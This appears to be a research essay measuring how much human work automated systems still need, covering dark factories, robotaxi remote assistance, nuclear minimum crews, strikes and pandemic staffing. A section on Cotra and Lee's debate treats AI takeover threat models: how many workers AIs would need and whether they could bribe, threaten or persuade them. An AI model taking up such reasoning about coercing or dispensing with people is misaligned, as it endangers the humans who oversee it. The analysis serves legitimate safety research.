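The Chinese carmaker Zeekr's plant near Ningbo is one of the most publicised examples. Carsifu's *Zeekr Intelligent Factory* reports 703 robots and an automation rate of 100% in the welding section, which it calls truly "unmanned". In 2025 a Zeekr vice-president claimed more than 800 robots and "almost complete lights-out production" there, according to CleanTechnica. According to a Wall Street Journal video, the dark factory is one area of the plant, workers go in to maintain the robots, and people still assemble the cables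 that run through each car.

In *We've been inside the Chinese EV factory where robots outnumber people*, Buckley (2026) reports 900 robots and 100 people in the welding shop of the Zeekr plant, where the people mostly monitor and maintain the machines. At least 800 more people work in final assembly, out of 1,700 in the whole factory. AFP's *Foreign carmakers strive for 'China Speed' to stay in race* (2025) put the workforce at around 2,500. Zeekr may have cut about 800 jobs between the two reports, or the figures may cover different parts of the site.

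The welding claim and the 100 people are compatible if the 100% refers only to the welds, since robots may well make all of them. The automation is impressive by ordinary standards. Buckley compares the plant with Nissan's in Sunderland, which makes roughly as many cars with over 6,000 workers. But three sets of journalists went inside and all found people, including some whose job is to keep the robots working. The shop would score 100% on a list of steps that included "weld the body" but omitted "maintain the welding robots".

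The evidence for Xiaomi's phone factory in Beijing is thinner. When it opened in 2024, the company's founder, Lei Jun, said that "100% of the key processes are automated", according to New Atlas. BGR's *Xiaomi's Dark Robot Factory Can Make A Phone Every Second Without People* later turned this into the broader claim that the factory operates without any human workers on site.

Xiaomi's smartphone factory does have workers. Duc (2026), in *Inside Xiaomi’s near-fully automated factory that assembles a smartphone in 6 seconds*, describes people loading components into the machines that build circuit boards and moving finished phones to the packaging equipment. SlashGear's *How Xiaomi's Dark Factory Robots Can Pump Out A Phone* says workers also handle supervision and maintenance, and reports Xiaomi's figure of 81% automation for the whole production line. The 100% figure seems to be higher because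 it covers only the processes counted as "key". Neither article explains how Xiaomi calculated the 81%, and Duc's photographs and most of his figures come from the company. No independent party seems to have checked them.

An ore-processing plant is closer to critical infrastructure than a car or phone factory. *探访“黑灯工厂”* ("Visiting the dark factories"), by 武 and 洪 (2026) of the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, describes one owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Large mills grind the ore while robots inspect the equipment and clean the floor, and machines handle everything from raw material to finished product. Staff control the process from a centre two kilometres away. By Siemens' definition the plant could count as dark, although people run it. The article doesn't give the number of staff or identify who repairs the mills.

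The same reporters visited a dark workshop at Shenyang Machine Tool and found almost nobody there at ten in the evening. A manager said that one person used to look after at most two machines, and that production efficiency had since risen by 50%. If he meant output per worker, each unit still takes two thirds as much labour as before.

An older claim about the Japanese robot maker Fanuc is more useful than any of these percentages because it includes a length of time. By 2003, its plant near Mount Fuji could run unsupervised for up to a month while robots built about 50 other robots a day, according to a CNN Money report that VnExpress cites. The plant may still have received parts during that month, and someone presumably came back afterward to restock and repair the line.

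## How often people intervene, on site or remotely

Fanuc's month without supervision is a measure of the time between human visits. An intervention rate generalises this to any automated system:

intervention rate = number of times a person acts ÷ hours run, distance covered or units made

People may intervene on site, for example by freeing a jammed machine, or remotely, for example by responding to a prompt from the machine's software. A related metric is the number of machines per remote operator.

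Systems with the same share of automated steps can differ in how often they need people to intervene. Two fleets of driverless trucks would look equally automated on most lists of steps, even if each truck gets stuck once every 10,000 hours in one fleet and once every 100 hours in the other. If trucks get stuck independently at a rate r per hour and nobody frees them, the share still moving after T hours is e^(−rT). After a week, 98% of the first fleet would still be moving and 19% of the second.

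The number of machines per operator is a less direct measure, because it also depends on how long each intervention takes:

operators busy on average = machines × interventions per machine-hour × hours per intervention

A fleet of 1,000 machines keeps ten operators busy if each machine needs help once an hour for 36 seconds, or once every ten hours for six minutes. There are 100 machines per busy operator in both cases, but the machines need help ten times as often in the first.

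### California's disengagement reports

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case, largely because of California. The state has required companies testing these cars to report their "disengagements" every year since 2014, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' announcement *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately. For a car with no driver, it was a deactivation needed for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

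The California DMV says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, even though miles per disengagement looks like a way to rank them. One reason is that test drivers have to judge when safety requires them to take over. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if the cars are identical.

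Test routes affect the disengagement rate at least as much. Suppose a car disengages once every 10,000 miles in a quiet suburb and once every 500 miles in a city centre. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it has 105 disengagements, or one every 952 miles. If it instead drives 90,000 miles in the suburb and 10,000 in the city centre, it has 29, or one every 3,448 miles. The car is no better, and the company has probably learned less, because it has done less testing on the roads where the car disengages most often.

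The reports also left out most driving. They covered tests on California's public roads but not simulations, private roads or commercial service under a deployment permit. Companies logged a total of about 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. That is an average of about 22 million a year.

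The definition of a disengagement also did not cover remote advice. A car stays in autonomous mode when a remote worker tells it which way to go, so a company could give such advice every five minutes and report no disengagements.

### What companies have to report now

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, which will take effect in phases (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules replace disengagements with measures including system failures, hard braking, miles travelled and "vehicle immobilizations".

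An immobilisation happens when a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, on site or remotely. Companies must report how long the car was stopped, what they tried before someone moved it, and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. Unlike the disengagement rule, this reporting rule applies to commercial service as well as testing.

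This measures dependence better because it counts the times a car actually needed a person to move it. But it leaves out remote advice and cars that pull off the road and wait for help.

The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, uses a broader measure, and Inside Global Tech reports that the new rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged. The commission defines a "stoppage event" as a stop of at least 120 seconds in which the car cannot proceed without outside assistance, including remote advice. Waymo (2026), in a filing with the commission, objects that nobody can be certain the advice was necessary without an expert review of each stop. The objection is reasonable and applies to nearly any count of interventions, because a car that received an answer from a person might have managed without it.

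### Seventy agents and three thousand cars

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff help their vehicles. All seven refused to say, according to his office's report on the investigation, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies gave different reasons for not disclosing how often their vehicles request remote help. Aurora (2026), which makes driverless trucks, replied only that the frequency varies. In their letters, May Mobility argued that the companies' figures have no common standard and could mislead, while Tesla and Waymo cited trade secrets. Waymo also called the raw number of requests immaterial because its cars resolve the vast majority before an agent answers. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, offered another explanation, telling Wired that the figures would show how far away truly autonomous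 vehicles are, according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*.

The number of remote agents on duty limits how much help Waymo's cars can get. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 cars, for a fleet of 3,000 that drove over four million miles and gave over 400,000 rides a week (Waymo, 2026). Seventy agents around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, which is at most 11 seconds per mile, or 106 seconds per ride. A human driver averaging 20 miles an hour spends 180 seconds on each mile. Remote assistance therefore takes at most about 6% of the time a human would spend driving, and less if the agents spend part of their shifts waiting.

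Waymo has removed most of the labour of driving, but this is weak evidence about whether the cars could operate without the remaining few percent.

The table shows the available ratios. The figures for the Chinese companies WeRide and Pony.ai come from *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), a Swedish article in Elektroniktidningen that relies on a newsletter's account of the companies' earnings calls.

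| | Vehicles per remote operator |
|---|---|
| Waymo, February 2026 | 43 |
| WeRide, 2025 | 40 |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony.ai | 20 |

WeRide's ratio quadrupled in a year. This probably reflects real improvement, though shorter calls or busier operators would also raise the ratio. The Saudi figure suggests that a ratio from one place may not apply in another.

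The ratios may also count different things. Waymo's ratio of 43 cars per agent counts only the agents on duty. Keeping 70 seats filled day and night all week takes about 294 people working 40 hours each, and counting all of them would give about ten cars per agent. The number of cars can also be misleading, since some will be parked or charging.

Waymo's figure is already out of date. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) describes a plan to expand the fleet five-fold by the end of 2027, which implies about 4,000 cars in October 2026. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo expects its cars to make fewer requests per mile as its software improves, and says this has already happened, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing the rate.

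Even a published intervention rate would need a careful choice of which miles to count. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Dividing the same interventions by all miles driven would therefore give a rate only a little over half the rate per passenger-carrying mile.

### Advice and remote driving

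In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or suggests a path, and its software decides whether to follow the suggestion. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates.

Most of the companies say their remote staff only assist the cars and don't drive them. Waymo has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but the company said in its letter that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour, to avoid waiting for someone to come and move the car.

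The distinction between driving a car remotely and advising it matters for safety, because remote driving is much more sensitive to connection delays. But the distinction is less clear-cut than the companies suggest, since a remote agent's advice can determine what the car does. According to Markey's office, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

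The distinction matters less for measuring dependence on people. Aurora says its trucks stay safe if no remote specialist responds, because they can carry out a manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. But a truck that has pulled over is no longer making its delivery. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, monitors how busy its remote staff are and will reduce the number of cars available if necessary, according to its letter. The amount of service it can offer therefore depends partly on how many remote staff are working, even though none of them drives the cars.

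Advice from remote agents may be easier to automate than remote driving. If agents nearly always confirm what the car was going to do, the company can eventually stop asking them.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure hit almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply.

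The first traffic signals failed at about noon, and Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests rose well above normal and the agents fell behind. Cars waiting for answers stood still at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

An average rate of help requests would not have predicted Waymo's backlog during the blackout. Suppose each of 3,000 cars normally needs 30 seconds of help an hour, which keeps 25 agents busy. If 800 of those cars then reach a dark traffic signal every three minutes and need 30 seconds of help each time, they alone require about 133 agents. With 70 on duty, the queue grows for as long as the blackout lasts. These request rates are invented, but the mechanism matches the sudden spike and backlog that Waymo described.

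The number of interventions that evening depends heavily on the definition. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops that met the commission's definition. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so at most 63 ended with someone retrieving it. That is consistent with ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, in which officials said more than 60 cars were moved by hand.

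The 829 cars ran for at most 9,119 hours in total in that time. They therefore stopped for two minutes or more at least once every 6 hours of running, on average. Based on the same maximum, someone had to come and move a car about once every 150 hours. Waymo points out that some of the stops had ordinary causes such as traffic. Neither figure would include a request that an agent answered within 30 seconds.

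Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some stuck robotaxis were blocking others, so agents might have had to free particular cars first. Counting each car's interventions separately doesn't capture this dependence between cars.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems partly right, but the software also determined how often the cars requested confirmation. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes these requests as a precaution from its early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and Waymo has since given them information about regional blackouts so that they make fewer requests. If this works, many of the requests were not strictly necessary,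 and the intervention rate overstated how much the cars needed people.

Other infrastructure could have the same problem on a larger scale. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI systems cope with the normal variation in their training data but struggle with cascading failures. They would let machines balance loads on a grid in milliseconds, require human approval for restoring service after a failure, and leave people in command during a crisis. The paper proposes how to govern such systems but does not test any. A grid run this way could go for months with almost no interventions and then need many skilled people on the same day.

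Sharma and Pursiainen note that EU law requires people to be able to oversee high-risk AI in infrastructure. Some future interventions may therefore result more from legal duties than from technical limits.

### Workers out of sight

According to Markey's office, the public knew little about robotaxi companies' use of remote workers before its investigation. Waymo calls its cars fully autonomous, but it revealed at a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of its remote agents work in the Philippines, about half of them according to Waymo's letter.

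Waymo replied that the agents never drive, that they respond only when a car requests help, and that the car can reject their advice. The company had published an explanation of remote assistance, with videos, in 2024, although few passengers may have known about these workers.

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin show how a company could appear to need fewer people without actually needing fewer. In January 2026, Elon Musk said the robotaxis were driving with no safety monitor in the car. According to Futurism, Electrek reported that Tesla appeared to have people watching each robotaxi from a second car that followed it for the whole trip. If so, each robotaxi still needed at least one person to monitor it.

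Counting interventions can understate how much human work a remotely piloted humanoid needs. If one person pilots the robot for an eight-hour shift, a log might record a single intervention. A robotaxi that needs ten seconds of advice every hour would have eight interventions in the same period, although the humanoid takes up 360 times as much human time. Measuring minutes of human work per machine-hour would correctly show that the humanoid needs more.

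### Haul trucks, cranes and repair crews

Driverless haul trucks in mines and automated cranes in container ports work in more controlled places than city streets, so they may need less help with unexpected situations. They still need repairs, which an intervention rate can easily leave out.

Suppose a mine runs 40 haul trucks around the clock with four crews of 40 drivers, plus 60 mechanics, for a total of 220 workers. If the trucks become driverless and each controller supervises ten of them, the mine needs four controllers per crew, or 16 in all, who can work in a distant city. The number of people directing the trucks falls by 90%, but the total workforce falls by only 65%, to 76, and the 60 mechanics still have to be at the mine. The number of trucks per controller doesn't account for these mechanics, who make up nearly four fifths of the remaining workers.

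A port could depend on very frequent human interventions. If its cranes stack containers automatically but a person has to steer each container the last metre onto a lorry, the rate is one intervention per lorry loaded. One operator might serve several cranes in turn and spend only seconds on each container, but no container could leave by road without the operator.

Robotaxis also need workers on site. In its letter, Waymo describes remote agents as a relatively small part of the staff supporting its fleet. The others include mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, and people who get the cars ready for passengers. Their scheduled work at a depot doesn't count as a disengagement, a stoppage or an immobilisation, so a car could go a year with no requests for help and still need a mechanic several times.

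### A rate that others could check

A comparable rate would need a log of every human action on a machine, including scheduled maintenance. Each entry would record how long the person spent, whether they were on site, whether they advised, controlled or repaired the machine, and whether the machine had stopped. Companies could then publish human minutes per machine-hour, the number of times a machine could not continue alone, and the largest number of people needed at once. They would have to report these figures separately for each type of route or task, so that moving to easier work did not look like progress.

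Much of the remote part of this log already exists. Aurora, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox told Markey that they record what their remote staff do. Waymo also had the certification company TÜV SÜD audit its remote assistance in 2025, including whether staff were assisting the cars rather than driving them remotely. An auditor with that access could calculate the rate from the original records, and a regulator could publish it after a delay to protect trade secrets.

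Even an independent log would not show which interventions were necessary. To find out, a company could leave a random sample of vehicles' requests for help unanswered on a closed test track and record how many vehicles started moving again without help.

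## The smallest workforce, and how long a system runs without it

Testers could ignore a robotaxi's requests for help on a test track to see how one car copes without its remote staff. Two further metrics apply the same idea to a whole power grid or supply chain: the minimum workforce for a given period, and the unattended running time once everyone has left. Of all the metrics, these come closest to the target quantity N(S, T), because they don't use robots, hours or steps as a proxy for it.

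### How the need for people grows with time

The two metrics are linked because some work can wait much longer than other work. Suppose a power company has four groups of workers.

| Work | How long it can wait | People | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and adjusting the controls | 1 hour | 10 | 10 |
| Delivering fuel | 30 days | 20 | 30 |
| Repairing equipment | 3 months | 100 | 130 |
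| Making new turbines and transformers | 20 years | 5,000 | 5,130 |

The company needs nobody to run for half an hour, 10 people for a week, 130 for a year and 5,130 for fifty years. Its unattended running time is one hour, because that is how long the most urgent work can wait. In general, if task i takes nᵢ people and can wait for a time sᵢ,

N(T) = the sum of nᵢ over all tasks with sᵢ < T

unattended running time = the smallest sᵢ

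Automation can improve one metric and hardly change the other. If software took over the controls, the unattended running time would rise from an hour to 30 days, but the fifty-year workforce would fall by only 0.2%. If the turbine factories automated 4,000 jobs instead, the fifty-year workforce would fall by 78%, but the company would still stop within an hour of everyone leaving.

The formula assumes that each person does one task, whereas a small crew would probably share several. It also assumes that nothing unusual happens. If a storm brings down power lines, repairs that could otherwise have waited three months must be done within a day.

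### Cotra's headcount

In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra asks how many people could drop dead today without affecting the AIs. She guesses that AI now needs tens of millions of people, which implies that nearly everyone else in the world could. Fifty million people, for example, would be about 0.6% of the world's population.

That answer holds only if all 50 million necessary workers survive. A disease that killed half of humanity at random would also kill about half of them, and the AIs would be in trouble until other people learned the missing jobs. The minimum workforce is therefore a count of carefully selected people, and a system can fail even when far more people than the minimum are still alive.

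Cotra doesn't say what period her guess covers, and the period would make a large difference. Running the existing data centres for a month takes power-station crews, grid operators and technicians, while running them for ten years also takes workers to mine materials, make chips and build the chip factories' machines. The count also depends on whether it includes the farmers and doctors who keep these workers alive.

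Cotra worries that a few coerced people or defectors could be enough for a takeover, so the order of magnitude of the workforce matters more than the exact number. AIs that needed 500 workers would have to bribe, threaten or persuade about as many people as work in a large hotel, but if they needed 20 million, they would have to keep something like the economy of a medium-sized country running against the wishes of most people in it.

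### People in every place

Lee doubts that the number of workers could fall to thousands while AIs still need people at all. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do most of the physical work, with only thousands of people doing the rest. Lee replied that the remaining tasks are spread well beyond his example of a Chilean mine. People have to cut timber, climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and move through crawl spaces to connect them. He concluded that the people doing the last 1% of each job could not all live in one area. He didn't know whether the total would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

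Scattered sites can greatly increase the number of workers a supply chain needs. Suppose a chain has 10,000 sites, and each needs two hours of human work a week. If all the sites were next to each other, 500 people working 40 hours a week could do all the work. If the sites are so far apart that each needs its own person, the chain needs 10,000 people. If someone has to be present at every site around the clock, it needs 42,000, because covering all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people per site.

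The distance between sites matters less if the work can wait. A travelling crew that looked after 20 sites would bring the total back to 500, before allowing for travel time, if no site needed help between visits. Lee's argument is therefore stronger for urgent jobs than for scheduled ones. A broken cable may be able to wait days for repair if the network has another route.

Even so, his argument makes a workforce of hundreds hard to imagine. Staffing one post around the clock at each of the 394 sites in Globaia's atlas of the AI supply chain would take about 1,650 people. The total could fall below a thousand only if many sites could run without workers for long periods.

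Lee also argues that if a thousand human-like bodies were enough, AIs could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing or replacing them. On that view, the stage that worries Cotra, in which AIs need only a few thousand people, might be short, because AIs could soon do without those people too.

### Removing people from AI research

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary.

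The headcount fixes the output and gives the number of people needed to maintain it. The research test removes all the people in one group and gives the output lost:

loss = 1 − (output without the people ÷ output with them)

The loss is easier to interpret than a step share or an intervention rate, because it measures what happens when people leave. But it covers only the group that leaves. The company that fired the researchers would still get electricity, chips and repairs from people elsewhere. AI research could pass the test with a loss of 10% while AIs still needed tens of millions of people to keep them running.

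The loss also depends on when you measure it. Cotra thinks that if AI agents replaced all human researchers today, they would probably get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. That is in effect an estimate of how long research can run unattended. The loss might be small in the first few days and 100% by the third month. She isn't certain, and allows that tens of thousands of agents producing very poor code might advance the field a little over several years.

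### Legal minimum crews

Nuclear power has some of the clearest published figures for minimum workforces. US federal regulations (eCFR) set the number of licensed operators a plant must have on each shift. A single reactor needs two senior operators and two operators while it runs, and one of each while it is shut down for refuelling. While the reactor runs, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

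Keeping four control-room posts filled around the clock takes about 17 people, each working 40 hours a week, before any allowance for holidays, illness and training. This figure excludes the mechanics, chemists and guards.

A legal minimum also reflects how much risk a regulator will accept. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors, adopted the staffing rule in July 1983. According to NRC guidance, the rule was a response to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and earlier regulations had required little more than a licensed senior operator at the facility. The NRC raised the minimum because it decided the old crews were too small to be safe, even though the reactors needed no more people to run than before.

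International standards are less specific. INRAG's *Covid19 and Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency requires enough staff to operate a reactor, shut it down and keep it safe while it shuts down. An official at the agency said this means identifying "a core group of staff". European countries with nuclear plants set their own minimum staff numbers.

The best-designed evidence on minimum crews comes from NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors and wants to run up to twelve of them from one control room. The existing rule would require a licensed operator at the controls for each fueled reactor, or up to twelve operators. NuScale proposed six in 2015 and later reduced this to three (NuScale 2021, which includes the NRC's evaluation).

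| | Senior operators | Operators | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule, reactor shut down | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard rule, reactor running | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| NuScale's first plan | 3 | 3 | up to 12 |
| NuScale's revised plan | 2 | 1 | up to 12 |

NuScale tested both plans in a control-room simulator. Nuclear Engineering International reports that, for the first, two crews each went through three scenarios over two weeks in August 2016, and the NRC audited one of the weeks. The company chose events with the heaviest workload and the greatest consequences for safety. For the second plan, it again used accidents, including some more severe than those the plant was designed for, as well as events that affect several reactors at once. The evaluators recorded how well the operators did their tasks, how heavy their workload was and how well they understood the plant's state.

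The NRC accepted the crew of three in May 2021. It also accepted that the crew would not include a shift technical advisor, an engineer it had required every plant to have on duty since 1980.

A great strength of this method is that it tests the worst hours, which an average intervention rate would have hidden, as it would have for Waymo during the San Francisco blackout. But the tests show only that three operators are enough, not that two are too few. The crew of six had passed as well, and since three could do the job, the first "minimum" was at least twice the real one. A simulator also has no real pumps to wear out, and its scenarios end long before anyone has to repair or restock anything.

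Three people running twelve reactors is a quarter of a person per reactor, compared with four under the standard rule. The control room would still be empty if those three people left, so the lower ratio does not mean the reactors can run without a crew, just as the fall in hours per ton at the ten-person plant, which came as output grew, did not mean the plant could run without its workers.

### Safe without people, or running without people

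New American rules may reduce the crews further. The NRC finalised Part 53, a licensing framework for advanced reactors, in 2026. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that it creates a category for plants whose designs meet the safety criteria without relying on human action to limit an accident. These plants may use operators under a general licence instead of individually licensed ones.

Even these plants must have enough operators to monitor the reactors continually, according to the eCFR, and their staffing plans must also cover maintenance, radiation protection, chemistry and other support work. A reactor in this category may be able to stay safe with nobody acting, but it wouldn't necessarily keep generating electricity, because the safest response to a problem is usually to shut down. A safe shutdown would protect people nearby but cut power to an AI population that relied on the reactor.

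### Systems allowed to run unattended

Other industries have gone further and run machinery with nobody present. The international convention on safety at sea allows ships to operate with the engine room unattended for periods if they have suitable alarms, fire detection and control from the bridge. Oil companies run some small offshore platforms from another platform or from shore, and crews visit by boat or helicopter. Many small waterworks have nobody on site at night.

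These arrangements have lasted for years in ordinary commercial use, which is good evidence that machines can handle routine operation. But in each case someone is available. A ship's engineers may be asleep on board, but an alarm will wake them, and the waterworks has an operator on call. Whether the machinery may be left unattended depends partly on how quickly someone can return.

The time between planned visits can also understate or overstate how long a system can run unattended. If a crew visits a platform every six weeks and always finds it working, the platform can run for at least six weeks, but it might fail in the seventh week or more than a year later. If an engine room is left unattended for 16 hours a day but an alarm brings an engineer down every second night, it often can't last even the 16 hours. A useful record would therefore include every unplanned visit and what would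 have happened without it.

### Strikes and lockouts

Strikes and lockouts come closer to a removal test because many workers actually leave. In July 2012 Consolidated Edison, New York City's electricity company, locked out about 8,000 union workers in a contract dispute. About 5,000 managers kept the power on for almost four weeks. During a 2015 strike by American refinery workers, managers and other replacements kept most of the affected refineries running.

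The New York company ran for a month without about 62% of these 13,000 people, but the share of labor it could do without was probably much smaller. If the managers worked 72 hours a week instead of 40, total hours fell by 31%. The company also stopped most meter reading and postponed major construction, so some of the work was waiting when the union members returned.

Many managers in such companies have done the jobs they supervise, and before a contract expires, companies train them to replace strikers. A strike therefore shows that a service can run for some weeks with a smaller staff who know it well. Outside the company, people were still generating the power, supplying the fuel and making the spare parts.

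### French reactors in the pandemic

The 2020 pandemic led EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, to publish something close to N for two periods. It said it could operate the plants for two weeks with up to 40% of staff missing, or for twelve weeks with 25% missing. *Continued safe operation of nuclear power generation plants during the Covid-19 pandemic* (Farrar, Cihlář and colleagues, 2020) includes these figures in a collection of news and public statements about European reactors, gathered over about three weeks for the European Commission. Mallet, reporting for Reuters, gave the first period as two to three weeks.

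EDF needed 60% of its staff to run for a few weeks and 75% to run for three months. The share needed rises with the length of the period, as the formula predicts.

A fixed limit on how much work the plants can postpone doesn't explain both figures. Twelve weeks with 25% of the workforce missing would create a backlog equal to three weeks of the whole workforce's labour. With 40% missing, the same backlog would take seven and a half weeks to build up, not two or three. Exhaustion among the remaining staff or work too urgent to postpone could explain the difference.

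EDF more likely took the periods from the epidemic it was planning for. NucNet's *Special teams can be mobilised if needed, says Paris-based nuclear society SFEN* describes the two to three weeks as the length of the pandemic's peak, and says that EDF had used the same plan for SARS in 2003 and swine flu in 2009. In that case, the figures show how long EDF expected people to be absent, and the plants might have been able to run for longer. What happened in the pandemic doesn't show whether they could, because EDF declined to tell Reuters how many staff were absent.

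EDF also made a much larger cut at its Flamanville plant. De Clercq (2020), in *France's EDF to Reduce Flamanville Nuclear Plant Staffing Over Virus*, reported that the company would reduce the staff from 800 to about 100, keeping only those responsible for safety and security. Both reactors were already offline for maintenance, so the cut doesn't show that the plant could generate electricity with an eighth of its workforce.

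Many people outside the plants kept working. The French regulator, ASN, reported that the fuel company Orano continued to supply fresh fuel and remove spent fuel. Operators also planned to move staff between plants and renew the licences of retired workers, according to Farrar and colleagues. EDF switched from three shifts a day to two at its British plants and drew up a list of people who had left control-room jobs in the past 12 to 18 months, Utility Week reports. A plant that can run for three months with a quarter of its staff missing may therefore depend on a reserve of trained people that doesn't appear in its headcount.

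### The repairs that waited

Worker shortages mostly affected maintenance. Farrar and colleagues explain that a reactor usually has to stop every 12 to 24 months for refuelling, and that crews use the stop for inspections and repairs they can't do while it runs. The work brings several hundred extra people to the site, including many contractors and some specialists from abroad. The minimum workforce needed to run a reactor for two years is therefore hundreds of people larger than the minimum for two weeks.

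Some nuclear operators kept to their plans for refuelling stops, while others delayed the stop, refuelled without the usual maintenance, or postponed part of the work to the next stop. EDF changed its maintenance schedule and expected to produce about 300 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity in 2020 (EDF, 2020). *EDF lowers annual output forecast to 300 TWh* (World Nuclear News, 2020) reports that the original forecast was 375 to 390 terawatt-hours and that EDF had extended the stops at three reactors by five months.

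That is a drop of 20 to 23%, but the missing workers didn't cause all of it. EDF also expected demand to fall by as much as 20%, and it planned to take some reactors offline in the summer and autumn to save fuel for the winter. The company didn't separate these causes. Still, a study that ended after the first twelve weeks would have missed most of the delay to maintenance.

### Living in the control room

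New York's grid operator, NYISO, tried to protect its control-room staff by isolating them. Its *Keeping the Lights on in Unprecedented Times* (2026) reports that 37 volunteers moved into trailers at its two control centres on 23 March 2020 and stayed for about eight weeks. They were 31 grid operators, two managers, two facilities staff and two caterers. One centre ran the grid at night and the other by day.

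Seven of the 37 were on duty at a time, in 12-hour shifts, according to Daily Energy Insider's *In isolation, NYISO volunteers work to keep power running*. They were in charge of the grid for a state of nearly 20 million people. If all seven were operators, the 31 operators worked an average of 38 hours a week. At 60 hours a week, about 20 could have done the same work, so 31 was probably not the minimum.

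The operators would have been hard to replace. Greentech Media's *New York’s Coronavirus Threat Pushes Grid Operators to Work and Live* reports that the job takes months of training on systems that show tens of thousands of data points, updated every six seconds. Demand was unusually low that spring, which made some of the work easier, but low demand also tends to raise the voltage, which the operators had to keep within safe limits.

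The figure of seven people on duty covers only the control of the grid. IPPNY's *COVID-19 and the Power Sector* reports that NYISO considered power station staff across the state crucial to reliability and would support exempting them from any travel restrictions. National Grid, a utility that serves part of the state, isolated about 200 control-centre employees for 30 days at a time, according to WBUF's *National Grid Buffalo Employees Are Living at Work During COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020). Line crews, fuel suppliers and the people who restocked the trailers were also working.

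NYISO's isolation kept its operators healthy, so it also didn't test how the grid would run without them. The company had practised for isolation but had never done it before (Northey and Iaconangelo, 2020). If infection had spread through both control centres at once, local utilities would have helped to run the grid, which would have been a much harder test.

### Models of worker absence

Where events are lacking, researchers can model what absence would do. One approach, the inoperability input-output model, adapts the method behind embodied labour:

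q = A\*q + c\*

Here q lists the fraction of output each industry loses, c\* is the part it loses directly because its own workers are absent, and A\* gives how strongly a loss in one industry affects the others.

Suppose absent train crews reduce the railways' output by 10%. For every percentage point of output the railways lose, power stations run short of coal and lose half a point. For every point the power stations lose, the railways lose another fifth of a point. In total, the railways lose 11.1% of their output and the power stations lose 5.6%, even though every power-station worker is present. This calculation is useful because companies that plan separately can miss such effects.

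The weakness is in c\*. Some versions multiply the share of workers absent by wages as a share of the industry's revenue. If wages are 20% of revenue and 40% of workers are absent, the direct loss is 8%. With every worker absent, which is the case that matters for self-sufficient AI, the formula gives a direct loss of only 20%, even though a plant that can't run without an operator would lose all its output. The model also usually treats all workers as equally important and ignores stocks, so a coal pile that would last a month makes no difference to the result.

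A threshold model suits a control room better. Output stays normal until the crew falls below its minimum, and then stops. Suppose a plant has 20 licensed operators and needs eight of them each day. If each operator independently has a 40% chance of being absent, an average of 12 come to work, and the chance of having fewer than eight on a given day is about 2%.

That result depends heavily on the workers falling ill independently. If the 20 work in two groups of ten, and each group has a 40% chance of falling ill as a whole, independently of the other, the chance of having nobody is 16%. The average number absent is the same as when workers fall ill independently. This is a good reason to keep crews apart, as NYISO did. Farrar and colleagues also found that European operators separated key teams.

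Workers can also stay away by choice. Mallet reports that more than a dozen workers, mostly contractors, walked out of three French nuclear plants because they feared catching the virus from the equipment that checked them for radiation. A model based on infection rates alone would leave out such absences. All these models also assume that most people stay at work and that the others come back, so they can't simply be extended to a permanent loss of all workers.

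### What partial drills could show

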